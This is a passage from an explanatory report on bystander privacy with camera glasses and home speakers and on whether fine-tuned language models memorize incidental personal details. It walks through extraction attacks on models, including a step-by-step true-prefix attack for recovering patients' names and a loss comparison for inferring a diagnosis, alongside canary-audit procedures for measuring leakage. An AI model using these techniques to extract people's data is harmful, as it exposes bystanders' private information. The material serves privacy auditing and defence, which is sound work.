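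Bystanders and wearers differed most over control. Across all scenes, bystanders wanted significantly more say over sharing, and more prior consent, than wearers were willing to give. In the gym, the gap reached 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for prior consent. Wearers with more experience of the glasses were less concerned about privacy, but bystanders' concern was about the same however familiar they were with the glasses. A company that tests a product only on enthusiastic users could easily underestimate other people's objections.

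Wang and colleagues conclude that the two sides' needs are structurally incompatible, but their numbers don't support a claim that strong. The average difference in concern is about half a point, and the groups differed significantly overall on only two of the ten kinds of information and protection. Participants were also responding to imagined situations, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses. More than 80% of participants had a university degree. The survey is good evidence that a gap exists and grows in sensitive places, but weaker evidence of how people would behave or of attitudes in other countries.

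In a second study, the researchers showed twelve privacy designs to ten pairs of participants. Each pair had one specialist in human-computer interaction and one experienced user of camera glasses. Participants rated each design out of seven and discussed it. The scores are rough because there were only twenty raters, but the discussions are good evidence of why particular designs fail.

### Ways to notify people and let them refuse

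An indicator light is cheap and leaves the product's functions intact. It protects people who are present, see it and know what it means. About 40% of surveyed bystanders gave each of four reasons it falls short: the light is small, it disappears in bright surroundings, strangers don't understand it, and wearers can cover it. One specialist thought two millimetres of tape would be enough to cover it, and the Atlantic Council found hundreds of online tutorials for removing the light. Users in the second study rated a ring of lights 5.7 for privacy protection, while specialists rated it 3.9. On a speaker that listens all day, a light that is always on gives guests very little information.

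People can hear a notice without looking at the device. Sound alerts were the most popular addition to lights in the survey, with support from 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers, though participants who discussed them in detail found them awkward. A host can also say that the speaker is on and offer to mute it, which takes a few seconds and gives guests a chance to refuse. This doesn't help people who arrive later or guests who feel unable to object in someone else's home. Fewer bystanders than wearers liked verbal notice (35% against 60%), perhaps because it relies on the wearer remembering to give it.

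Notice alone doesn't stop a recording, as one participant complained: "I know, but can I stop it?" Some designs let bystanders refuse through hand signals, special markers on clothing or phone apps that broadcast a preference, but bystanders then have to work to avoid something they never asked for. Users rated an app that let bystanders allow or deny each recording 5.8 for protection but 2.6 for convenience. One user pointed out that filming at a tourist site could mean negotiating with a hundred people. All of these signals depend on manufacturers building devices that obey them.

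With enrolled voices, the device keeps only the speech of people who have signed up. Marta reads a few sentences aloud, and the software turns her voice into a list of numbers. It does the same with each new stretch of speech, compares the two lists, and deletes the new audio if they differ by more than a set threshold. If this happens before transcription, Paul's remark never becomes text. But Marta then has to repeat anything useful he said, and the assistant may learn about his dialysis from her when she does.

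If the software mistakes 2% of guests' sentences for Marta's, and her guests speak 500 sentences in an evening, the device keeps about ten of them. A stricter threshold would let through fewer but would reject more of Marta's requests. The device also has to measure Paul's voice to decide that he isn't Marta. In Illinois, he could argue that this collects a voiceprint without his written release, even if the device deletes it a moment later.

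Face blurring hides the features that most easily identify someone in a picture. It protects bystanders best when the device blurs each frame before saving it, because blurring on a server requires sending an unblurred copy off the device. But blurring on the device uses power, and camera glasses have little to spare. One user could record only four ten-minute videos on a charge even without blurring. The software also has to infer who is the subject and who is in the background. Even if a detector finds a face in 99% of frames, a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second still shows that face in about three frames, and one may be enough to recognize the person. Blurring faces also leaves voices, clothes and surroundings unchanged.

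A no-capture zone disables recording in places such as changing rooms. It protects everyone there without their having to notice anything, and it earned the study's highest scores for privacy protection, 6.8 from specialists and 6.0 from users. It also blocks some legitimate recordings, and some participants called such products "deliberately crippled". Satellite positioning can't distinguish one floor of a building from another, so a gym's rule might also disable glasses in the café above it, or fail to disable them in the gym. A zone also does little about a speaker in Marta's living room, where the owner wants the device to work.

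A system that keeps nothing processes sound or images in temporary memory, produces the result and deletes the input. This protects Paul from later searches, leaks and training. But the assistant can't remember anything useful from the conversation, and engineers have less evidence when something goes wrong. The protection fails if a debugging log or cache keeps a copy, and outsiders can't easily check that none does. Deletion also doesn't prevent immediate harm. Glasses that recognize a stranger's face and display a name have already identified the person, even if they delete the picture a second later. According to the G7 compendium, Japan's regulator expects the operator of an advertising screen that estimates people's age or gender from their faces to state that purpose publicly, even if the screen deletes the images at once.

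### Consent or duties on design

Some lawyers and regulators treat the bystander's consent as the standard. CNIL advises anyone who wears smart glasses to obtain consent where necessary, and Illinois requires a written release for biometric data. One reason is respect, since the person who bears the risk should decide whether to accept it. Another is that bystanders know their own circumstances. Paul knows whether his employer would hold his illness against him, and no engineer can build that into a default setting. A company that must ask for consent also has to explain its plans, and may drop those it would rather not explain.

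Others think consent can't work for devices that record whatever is around them. The G7 compendium concedes that consent can be practically impossible to obtain from people in the background. Recording everyone's answer would also require identifying everyone, which would make the privacy problem worse. A strict consent requirement could also rule out valuable uses. New Zealand's commissioner points to glasses that describe the surroundings to blind people, who can't ask everyone in a street for permission before crossing it. On this view, the law should limit what manufacturers' products may do. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to prohibit biometric identification of third parties who haven't consented, whatever the device's user has agreed to. It also objects that warning lights make bystanders responsible for catching violations.

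Design duties also have weaknesses. Someone has to decide what counts as a sensitive place or an acceptable use, and a uniform rule will be too strict for some people and too lax for others. If manufacturers make those decisions, they have a commercial reason to be lenient. Bystanders also can't see whether a protection is working, so a person may feel just as uncomfortable when the software has blurred their face as when it hasn't.

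The two sides disagree most about brief, incidental processing in public. There the case for design duties is stronger, because asking everyone is unrealistic and a device that deletes its input and identifies nobody does limited harm. The case for consent is stronger when a company wants to keep identifiable details or train on them. The objection that there is no time to ask is much weaker here, because training can wait. If the company can't find the bystander, it can leave the recording out of the training set, and the user still gets the service. Training methods such as differential privacy can limit how much a model reveals about any one person, but using them doesn't mean that person has given permission.

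For Marta's speaker, the company should therefore build in the protections that don't depend on Paul. It should discard guests' speech once the request is complete, exclude guests from training, and let anyone in the room mute the device by voice, without an account. If the company still wants recordings of guests for training, it can recruit and pay people who know what they are agreeing to.

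## What models memorize from details irrelevant to their task

Suppose the company behind Marta's speaker ignores that advice and trains on her conversations, but computes the loss only on the assistant's replies. Paul's dialysis is mentioned only in the prompt, so the model is less likely to retain it, but it still might. Only experiments can show whether a stranger could later extract such details from the model.

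### Names in hospital letters

The experiment closest to Paul's case used patients' records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents whose personal details appeared in the inputs but not in the answers the models learned to give. Their largest set of real documents was 26,306 German discharge summaries, the letters a hospital sends to a patient's doctor. The model's task was to write the follow-up plan from each letter, and the researchers masked the personal details they detected in the plans. They also used 2,553 German pathology reports, from which the model extracted facts about tumours, and about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which it sorted into 52 types.

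To look for names afterwards, they used a true-prefix attack, which gives the model the exact text that came before a name in training:

1. Pick a name in a training letter and cut the letter off just before it.
2. Give the model the last 50 tokens before the cut. They might end with "Medical history: Mr".
3. Let the model continue for up to 25 tokens, always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding).
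4. Count a hit if the continuation contains the right name, allowing for small differences in spelling.
5. For the enhanced version, add the name's first letter, so that the prompt ends with "Mr W".

An attacker would need the letter with only the names missing, which is roughly an anonymized medical record. The researchers ran the same test on each model before fine-tuning. The table shows hits in the enhanced test on the discharge summaries, with the number of distinct names in brackets.

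| Model (billions of weights) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 (1) | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen 3 (1.7) | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The smallest Llama model placed names correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but the number of distinct names stayed at 15. The 91 is also an outlier. Szep and colleagues trained this model five times with different random seeds, and the other four runs gave between 29 and 36 correct placements. Without the first letter as a hint, the model got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. Among the other small models, Qwen 3 showed the clearest rise, while the models with 8 and 12 billion weights started with higher counts that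 fell after fine-tuning.

The other datasets add little to the case. On the pathology reports, the greedy test found no names before or after fine-tuning. On the synthetic documents, hits rose from 3,402 to 3,601, but the number of distinct names fell slightly.

Szep and colleagues also tested other kinds of personal detail in the discharge summaries. In the plain test, the smallest Llama model's hits fell from 2,148 to 1,378 after fine-tuning, out of roughly 231,000 details. Nearly all the drop came from postcodes, which fell from 775 hits to 30. Hits on dates, which made up most of the rest, barely changed. The researchers think fine-tuning replaced some of the model's generic guesses with text in the style of the letters.

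One result does point toward memorization, since the model gave the patients' and doctors' names clearly higher probabilities after fine-tuning than before. But reading thousands of hospital letters should make a model better at predicting names in such letters generally, and this measurement doesn't distinguish that skill from memory of particular people.

How often a name occurred in the letters explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. That figure may overstate the effect of repetition, because it counted correct names even when the model put them in the wrong letters. A common surname such as Müller is both frequent in a German hospital's files and easy to guess. Personal details in the letterheads were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the step size in training) about tenfold. The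 researchers suspect that a detail's surroundings and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency, though they didn't test this directly.

### Telling a memory from a good guess

A model can guess a name correctly without having memorized it. After "Mr W" in a German letter, "Wagner" and "Weber" are reasonable guesses, and larger models guess better. The untuned Gemma model with 12 billion weights got 90 names right in private letters that it had almost certainly never seen. The fine-tuned version got 70 right, and someone who tested only that version would have reported 70 leaked names.

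The error can be much larger. In another test, Szep and colleagues told the smallest Llama model that it was doing data recovery and counted any name that appeared anywhere in the dataset. Given the first letter as a hint, the fine-tuned model produced 18,232 distinct names, which alone would suggest severe memorization, but the untuned model produced 17,780. The researchers conclude that the plain true-prefix test gives a lower bound on memorization, but nearly all of the extra names came from guessing.

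In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from public web text in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 527 email addresses correctly, about 1% of those tested. The prompt typically contained about 90% of the address when the model succeeded, often because it included the owner's name, and 50% when the model failed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Among prompts that contained less than half of the answer, the success rate was almost zero. With strong enough hints, the models also completed addresses that weren't in their training data.

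This is the best evidence that older leak figures are too high, but it has two limits. First, it concerns a model's main training on web text, while a company that fine-tunes on its customers' conversations uses far less data and may repeat it many times. Second, the strict count leaves out cases where a hint and a memory worked together. Paul's employer already knows his name, so a test that removes every prompt containing a helpful name could miss the attack that matters most to him.

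An evaluator needs two comparisons to separate memorization from guessing. Testing the untuned model shows how much can be guessed without the training data. Testing the fine-tuned model on similar documents that the developer left out of training shows how much it can guess from having learned their style, layout and common names. Only correct guesses in excess of both results are good evidence that the model memorized someone's details.

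### Traces that prompting doesn't find

A model can also retain something about a record without being able to recite it. Membership inference tests for this by comparing the model's loss on the record with its loss on similar records. A lower loss suggests that the record was in the training data. A common measure of the test's performance is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen one from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

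The tester must already have a candidate record. This requirement protects a random ten-digit number fairly well, but not a diagnosis. If the service reveals the model's probabilities, someone who wonders why Paul is never free on Tuesdays can write the sentence with "dialysis", "chemotherapy" and "physiotherapy" and see which version has the lowest loss.

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, used a version of this test on pictures. They invented 100 people, generated pictures of each, and trained a model with 4 billion weights to name the person in a picture. They also placed three random digits on the pictures as the person's "favorite number", a stand-in for something like a social security number. The loss covered only the answer, so the model never had to predict the number.

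Afterwards they took a new picture of each person and measured the model's loss on the name twice, once with that person's number on the picture and once with somebody else's. Early in training the two losses were nearly indistinguishable. After 100 passes through the training data, the AUC for telling them apart reached about 0.70, although the model almost never produced the number when prompted for it. Both numbers came from the training set, so the difference can't be due only to one number being more familiar, and the model must have linked particular numbers to particular people.

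The number was somewhat relevant to the task, because each person always had the same one and the model could use it as a clue to the name, even though the face was enough. Incidental details in ordinary life are often predictive in the same way. If Paul's treatment comes up whenever Marta plans a dinner with him, it helps predict that the reply will avoid Tuesday, and training can pick up the connection. Still, an AUC of 0.70 means that three comparisons in ten are wrong, and most developers would use far fewer than 100 passes.

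In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained two image-and-text models, each with about 7 billion weights, to answer questions about photographs. They stamped half of the photographs with one of five invented usernames and ID numbers, chosen at random. Over the whole dataset, the stamps gave no clue to the right answer.

Training works on small batches, though, and within a batch the connection can appear by chance. If "Sophia Chen" happens to be on three pictures whose answer is "a bus", the gradient for that batch partly treats her name as evidence of a bus. The researchers show that the variance of such chance covariances is proportional to 1/(*B* − 1), where *B* is the number of examples in a batch. With both quantities scaled to a variance of one, the typical chance correlation is 1/√(*B* − 1), or about 0.38 for a batch of 8 and 0.18 for a batch of 32. (Their proof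 then uses an inequality that sets a maximum on the probability of large correlations, where the argument needs a minimum, but the variance alone makes the point.)

The stamps changed the gradients. On one set of photographs, the similarity between the gradients with and without stamps was 92.0% for single examples and 96.7% for batches of eight, where 100% means the same direction. This fits the explanation, but almost any visible change to a picture alters the gradient, and rotating, flipping and brightening the pictures altered it more than the stamps did. Chance correlations also point in different directions from batch to batch, so many of them should cancel out.

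To see what the model retained from training, Ju and colleagues put usernames on new photographs and trained a probe to distinguish the five names used in training from five new ones. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. It was right 85.5% of the time on the original model and over 90% of the time on the fine-tuned one. Accuracy was high even on the original model because the username was visible in the picture, and the probe could learn which of the ten names belonged to which group. The increase after fine-tuning suggests that the model retained some information about the names it was trained on.

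The researchers further argue that the model had linked each username to its ID number, because a probe also reached 90% when they asked the model for the number. But the username was still visible, so the probe could have succeeded even if the model had not stored the number. When they asked for the number directly, the model never gave the right one. Each username had also appeared on roughly 6,500 training pictures, far more than most bystanders would. The stamps had little effect on the models' scores in most standard tests, so a developer who checks only those scores would probably not notice any change.

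### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, propose a measure that subtracts good guessing. A model that can predict a text well can also compress it into fewer bits, and a text to which the model gives probability *p* needs about −log₂ *p* bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts. The unintended memorization of a text *x* is the number of bits the trained model saves beyond the reference:

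memorized bits ≈ max(0, log₂ [*p*trained(*x*) / *p*reference(*x*)])

Suppose the reference assigns "dialysis" a probability of 0.001 after Paul's name, and the trained model assigns it 0.25. Encoding the word takes about 10 bits under the reference and 2 under the trained model, so the trained model has memorized about 8 bits about Paul. If the reference also assigns 0.25, perhaps because the sentence already mentions a kidney clinic, the measured memorization is zero. The result depends on the reference, and with a poor one it will include general knowledge as well as memorization.

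Morris and colleagues measured the most that small models can memorize by training them on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode them with the model's help must come from memorization. As the researchers added data, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the stored weights raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

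At that rate, a model with a billion weights could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so even the 5.6-million-weight adapter that Szep and colleagues used could hold about 600,000 of them. This is an extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, and the largest in the capacity experiment had about 20 million weights. But it suggests that builders shouldn't count on an adapter being too small to hold private details. When Szep and colleagues made their adapter eight times larger, hits in the enhanced test stayed at 40 and the number of distinct names rose from 17 to 23.

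On real text, the amount of data matters as much as the size of the model. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about each text and relied more on general patterns. With enough data and no duplicates, it completed training texts no more often than unseen texts, so generalization explained all of the apparent extraction. Membership inference also became less effective. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, its score fell from about 0.96 with 19 million short training texts to 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 is guessing.

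This helps explain why eight membership tests by Luo and colleagues scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on models trained on huge collections of web text. It is less reassuring for a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand conversations, because the model has plenty of capacity for each one. Failing to extract any training data from such a model doesn't prove it is safe. In some experiments by Morris and colleagues, membership inference scored 0.97 when the extraction rate was zero.

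### Repetition and rewording

Privacy engineers often remove duplicate records because they expect models to memorize what they see repeatedly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) give a reason to look for more than exact copies. They taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. The model trained either on the same statement repeated in two formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers and practical consequences.

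A model trained on repeated statements of a fact could often state it but failed to apply it, for instance to say whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve its answers to such questions. Training on varied examples largely closed this gap. After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen if it had seen varied examples, and 1% if it had seen repeated statements. With a second set of facts, the figures were 36.8% and 2.9%.

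A further experiment showed that these long-term figures depend mainly on whether the later facts are taught in varied wording. The researchers taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the wording of the first fact and the later ten separately. Accuracy on the original fact rose by 37.6 percentage points when the ten later facts had varied wording. Varying the wording of the original fact made no clear difference to whether the model retained it.

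The model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about some facts, but the typical fact in this group still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. The model often answered with a more recent fact instead.

Over a year, Marta might tell her assistant that Paul can't do Tuesdays, that his clinic has moved, that he has to avoid bananas and that he is waiting for a kidney. Each remark is different, so a filter for duplicates wouldn't remove any of them, and counting uses of the word "dialysis" would miss them too. If the assistant's replies discuss his illness in equally varied ways, training on these conversations could enable the model to answer questions about Paul that nobody in the data asked. Later conversations are also likely to be varied, so training on them may resemble the condition in which models retained earlier facts.

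Variety has a similar effect with pictures. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, models trained on a single picture of each person overfit, while using a new picture of each person in every pass brought accuracy on unseen pictures close to 100%. Some of this learning carried over to text. In one set of runs, models that had learned people's names from pictures could also name 62% to 68% of them from written descriptions.

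Both studies deliberately taught facts and put them in the answers, so they provide little evidence about remarks that stay in the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues also presented each fact's examples together, whereas mentions of Paul would be scattered among thousands of other conversations. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied ones did, which may account for part of the forgetting. Even with varied examples, the model's score on a small test of general ability fell from 81% to 62%, so this training did more damage than a company would want in a model it released.

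### Which incidental details are most at risk

Models are most likely to memorize details that they must produce but cannot read in the prompt. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, trained a model with 20 billion weights on answers containing invented four-digit codes, planted secrets known as canaries. When the prompt also contained the code, the model learned to copy it. Even after 64 appearances, the model ranked the typical code barely above chance when the researchers removed it from the prompt. When the code was missing from the prompt during training, the model ranked the typical code first among all 10,000 possibilities after only 16 appearances.

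Removing personal details from only part of the training data could be worse than not removing them at all. If a company deletes a user's diagnosis from the prompts but leaves it in the replies, the model can no longer copy the word from the prompt and has to memorize it. The same thing can happen by accident when an assistant reads the diagnosis from a memory file and the training log records the reply but not the file.

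Models are also more likely to memorize unusual details. Morris and colleagues found that the texts with the rarest words were typically the ones their model memorized most. Given a single token, it could reproduce one Japanese sentence from a mostly English collection. This evidence comes from a small model trained on more text than it could memorize, but it is consistent with how the loss works, since surprising words produce the strongest corrections. An uncommon surname or a rare disease probably carries more risk than "Müller" or "flu".

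Evidence that models memorize details found only in the prompt is weaker. Training can link a detail to an answer it regularly accompanies, as with the favorite numbers, though so far the link shows up in a sensitive test after many training passes and not when someone asks the model directly. For details unrelated to the answer, the evidence is a modest probe result for names that appeared thousands of times and the hospital study, in which fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names recovered. The largest model in any of these studies had about 32 billion weights, and many experiments trained only adapters, so larger models and full retraining could behave differently.

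If Paul mentions his dialysis once and the reply doesn't repeat it, that detail is much more likely to leak from the calendar note or the transcript than from the model's weights. Before training on such conversations, a builder should search the replies first for such details, including paraphrases of them, because a detail in a reply is at greater risk of being memorized than one that appears only in the prompt.

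## Testing for memorization with planted secrets

A builder can search the replies to find which details are at risk, but not to find out whether the model has memorized them. Real details make a poor test because models can often guess them, so privacy engineers plant canaries in the training data. Canaries are invented records that each contain a random secret. General knowledge doesn't help a model guess the secret, and the tester knows exactly how often it appeared in training.

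Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. When they prompted the model with "My social security number is 078-", it supplied the remaining digits.

### Running a canary audit

Suppose the company behind Marta's assistant wants to fine-tune a model on logged conversations. An audit would go as follows:

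1. Choose secrets that resemble the real data at risk. For remarks like Paul's, the company can invent several hundred guests, write a conversation for each, and give each one a random four-digit door code or a medical treatment drawn at random from a list.
2. Keep half of these guests out of training. Their scores show how well the model can guess.
3. Insert the other half at several repetition counts, such as 1, 4 and 16, and at several points in the training run.
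4. Train with the same settings and number of steps as for the released model.
5. Give the model each guest's conversation again in three versions: with the secret hidden, with it shown, and with a different secret in its place.
6. Record what the model writes and how highly it ranks the true secret.

The three versions show whether a model has memorized the code or is copying it from the prompt. It has memorized the code if it produces the trained code when the prompt hides it, and it is copying if it produces the new code after the swap. An audit that used only the original conversation wouldn't distinguish the two.

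An unusual canary is easier to detect after training, but a typical one is better evidence about ordinary users' data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) tried to balance the two. They had a language model invent emails while choosing its words more randomly than usual, planted 3,000 of them among real emails from the company Enron, and kept another 3,000 as controls. After training, the invented emails gave a stronger signal than random tokens, filled-in templates or real Enron emails. They also contain nobody's private data, so engineers can read and repeat them freely.

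Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the released model. This tests the released model itself and avoids a second run, but the model then contains the canaries. In their main experiment, which used ten copies of each canary, canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, and they suggest using fewer in production. Carlini and colleagues instead trained a separate test model with identical settings.

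The company should count the canaries that survive its data filters, whichever run it uses. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes an audit of an image classifier in which a defence filtered out about 75% of the planted pictures and the measured leakage fell substantially. The drop is a real improvement if the filter removes risky user data at the same rate. But if the filter removes canaries because they look strange, the audit will understate the risk to real users.

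### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues score each canary by its exposure. The tester lists every value the secret could have had, asks the model for the probability of each, and sorts them from most to least probable. The position of the true secret is its rank:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.29. If the model ranks the true code first, exposure is 13.29 − log₂ 1, or 13.29 bits, the maximum. At rank 100, exposure is 13.29 − log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, and someone who guesses in the model's order needs 100 attempts, compared with an average of about 5,000 for random guessing. At rank 10,000, exposure is zero.

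Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that a model that has learned nothing about the canaries still has a mean exposure of about 1.44 bits, because a few canaries rank high by chance. The median is 1 bit, and a quarter of canaries exceed 2 bits. Jagielski prefers the median because outliers affect it less, but a builder should also look at the highest scores, since an average can hide a few people whose details leak.

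Exposure scores for different kinds of secret aren't directly comparable. If the company draws each guest's treatment from a list of 32, exposure can't exceed 5 bits, and a score of 5 bits means the model ranks the right treatment first. For a four-digit code, the same score means the model ranks the right code about 313th out of 10,000. For longer secrets, scoring every candidate takes too much computation, so testers rank the secret against a random sample of candidates.

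Carlini and colleagues applied the test to Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. They planted random word sequences between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The rarest showed no sign of memorization. The sequences planted 10,000 times reached about 10 bits, still too low for the researchers' methods to extract them.

### Secrets in the prompt and secrets only in the answer

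In October 2026, Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI published a test of how much such results depend on the canaries used. Their simplest task was rewriting rough emails in a professional style. Each of the 64 canaries had an invented sender with a name, an email address and a four-digit code. The model always learned to end the polished email with the code, but only some versions of the test included the code in the rough draft. The loss covered only the polished email.

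Further runs of the experiment used tasks where fine-tuning clearly improved performance: sorting customers' banking questions, answering questions about financial tables, and finding items in screenshots. In the screenshot canaries, the model was told to type a reference code that was either visible or masked in the picture. The models came from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families and had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights.

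The table gives the median exposure in three of these experiments, with the code hidden during the test. The highest possible exposure is 13.29 bits for the text tasks and 14.29 bits for screenshots, where the researchers ranked each code among 20,000 candidates.

| Task and model (billions of weights) | Code in prompt and answer | Code in answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Banking questions, GPT-OSS (20) | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 after 16 |
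| Financial tables, Qwen3 (14) | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 after 32 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL (7) | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 after 4 |

The first row gives the result from the previous section, and the other two tasks show the same pattern. Another test confirmed that the models trained on visible codes were copying. When the researchers swapped in a different code, the banking model reproduced the new one every time, and the screenshot model did so in 91% of cases.

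The difference arises because training pushes hard only toward tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Two of the Qwen3 models could copy all 256 test codes from a prompt before any fine-tuning. If a model copies a digit with a probability of 0.999, the push is only 0.001, and training barely changes the model. If the digit is missing from the prompt, the model can give it a probability of only about 0.1, and the push is 0.9. The model can then reduce its loss only by associating the code with whatever else the prompt contains, such as the sender's name. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a model that hasn't yet learned to copy might memorize even secrets that are visible in the prompt, so the result may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

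A model can also show high exposure for a secret without reciting it correctly. After 16 appearances without the code in the prompt, the largest screenshot model ranked the true code first in 199 of 216 tests but wrote it correctly in only 73. A tester who only read the model's answers would miss most of what it had retained.

### When redaction makes memorization worse

A filter that deletes a detail from the prompt but misses it in the reply recreates the conditions in the table's last column. If it removes "dialysis" from Marta's prompt but leaves "I'll avoid Tuesdays because of Paul's dialysis" in the reply, training pushes the model to associate dialysis with Paul. Leaving both copies in place would probably lead to less memorization, but it would also leave his diagnosis in the training set, where employees or intruders could read it.

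Replacing details with codes may not solve the problem either. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some models on prompts that gave the four-digit code in binary or as a sequence of fruit names, while the answer still used ordinary digits. Exposure was usually between the levels measured when the prompt showed the code in digits and when it left the code out. After 64 appearances, two models could convert every binary code they had seen into the right digits but failed on all 256 new ones, apparently because they had memorized the pairs without learning the rule. Similarly, if a company replaces Paul's name with "Guest 17" in prompts but leaves it in replies, the model could learn who Guest 17 is.

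The remedy is to redact the prompt and the reply together, including paraphrases, and to drop the example if the reply still contains a personal detail that the prompt no longer supports.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the hospital study, in which Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the probability of names that had appeared only in the prompts. Some of that increase could reflect better guessing, which random codes rule out. The hospital model also never had to write the names, whereas the OpenAI models had to write the code and could copy it.

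A detail that appears only in the prompt can also leave a trace that exposure doesn't measure. Exposure tests whether the model predicts the secret from the surrounding conversation. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues with invented people and their favorite numbers, the effect was in the opposite direction, since seeing a person's number made the model slightly more confident of the name. An auditor can test for this by swapping the guest's secret in the prompt and measuring whether the model's loss on the original reply changes, then running the same comparison on the untrained controls.

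### Timing and other records

Exposure depends on when a secret appears in training as well as how often. In the email task, Schwarzschild and colleagues moved eight appearances of each code from the first fifth of training to the last fifth. One model's median exposure rose from 3.26 to 6.80 bits because there was less training afterward to overwrite the codes.

That experiment used a constant learning rate. Many developers reduce the rate toward zero during training, so late examples change the weights very little. On the banking task, median exposure for canaries placed early, midway and late in training was 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29 bits with a constant rate, but 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32 bits with a falling one. A company that plants all its canaries in the last batch of a run with a falling rate could find little memorization in a model that has memorized much of its earlier data.

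A canary's exposure can also depend on the other canaries in the training data. Codes that appeared four times in the banking data had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29 bits when some of the others appeared up to 64 times. The second run also contained many more canaries in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A more controlled experiment used the same two groups of canaries and changed only whether group B came shortly before or shortly after group A. Putting group B first raised exposure for 86% of group A, by a median of 4.77 bits. The researchers don't know whether group B helped the model memorize group A when it came before, or interfered when it came after.

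This complicates step 3 of the audit. Mixing repetition counts in one run saves compute, but the frequent canaries tend to inflate the scores of the rare ones. The mixed run still works as a first screen because its errors usually overstate memorization. If it flags details that appear once or twice, a second run with only rare canaries can show whether that result depended on the frequent ones.

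Real personal data has similar effects. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on text containing email addresses. When they doubled the number of addresses, they could extract 283 instead of 57, and addresses from the original half also generally became easier to extract. Paul's risk may therefore depend partly on how many other guests' details are in the training set.

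### Planting bystanders in a product that learns

Most published audits add canaries directly to the training set. For a product that learns from ambient data, the company should plant canaries at the start of the pipeline, where real bystanders' data enters. It should also turn off stored memory during the test and audit that memory separately. Otherwise, the assistant might read a canary from a saved note rather than recall it from training.

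To test background speech, the company can record an invented guest, Ilse, saying "my locker is 4071" over the noise of dinner while someone else asks the assistant for a date. The recording then goes through the usual voice filter, transcription and redaction. If only 30 of 100 such remarks reach the training set, finding no memorized secrets may mostly mean that the microphone missed the remarks, and a guest sitting closer to the device would be less protected. The company can plant a second group of remarks directly in the transcripts to test whether the model memorizes those that reach training.

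Forwarded emails often contain bystanders' details far down in the quoted text, where the user may never have looked. The company can put Ilse's code there and ask the assistant for a summary or a reply. For images, it can put the code on a name badge or a letter in the background. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed only the part of the screenshot that showed the code, which is a good model because any other change to the picture could affect the result. Exposure also works for data other than text. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) uses it to audit models that predict people's movements, so the company could plant an invented weekly trip as the canary for an assistant that learns household routines.

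Each kind of canary should appear in three versions of the training examples: with the secret only in the input, in both the input and the reply, and only in the reply. The first resembles most bystanders' remarks, and the last reproduces a redaction failure. If each customer has a separate adapter, the company should plant secrets in test accounts and also check whether they leak to other accounts, since a leak between households is worse than one within a household.

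### What a clean result shows

A clean result means that one model, at one checkpoint, didn't reveal these planted secrets in response to these prompts. It is weaker evidence about unusual secrets, secrets that appear more often, or attackers with better prompts. The number of planted secrets also limits the conclusion. If the model recites none of 64, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.6% (at 95% confidence, assuming the secrets behave independently), which would be 46,000 people among a million bystanders with similar data.

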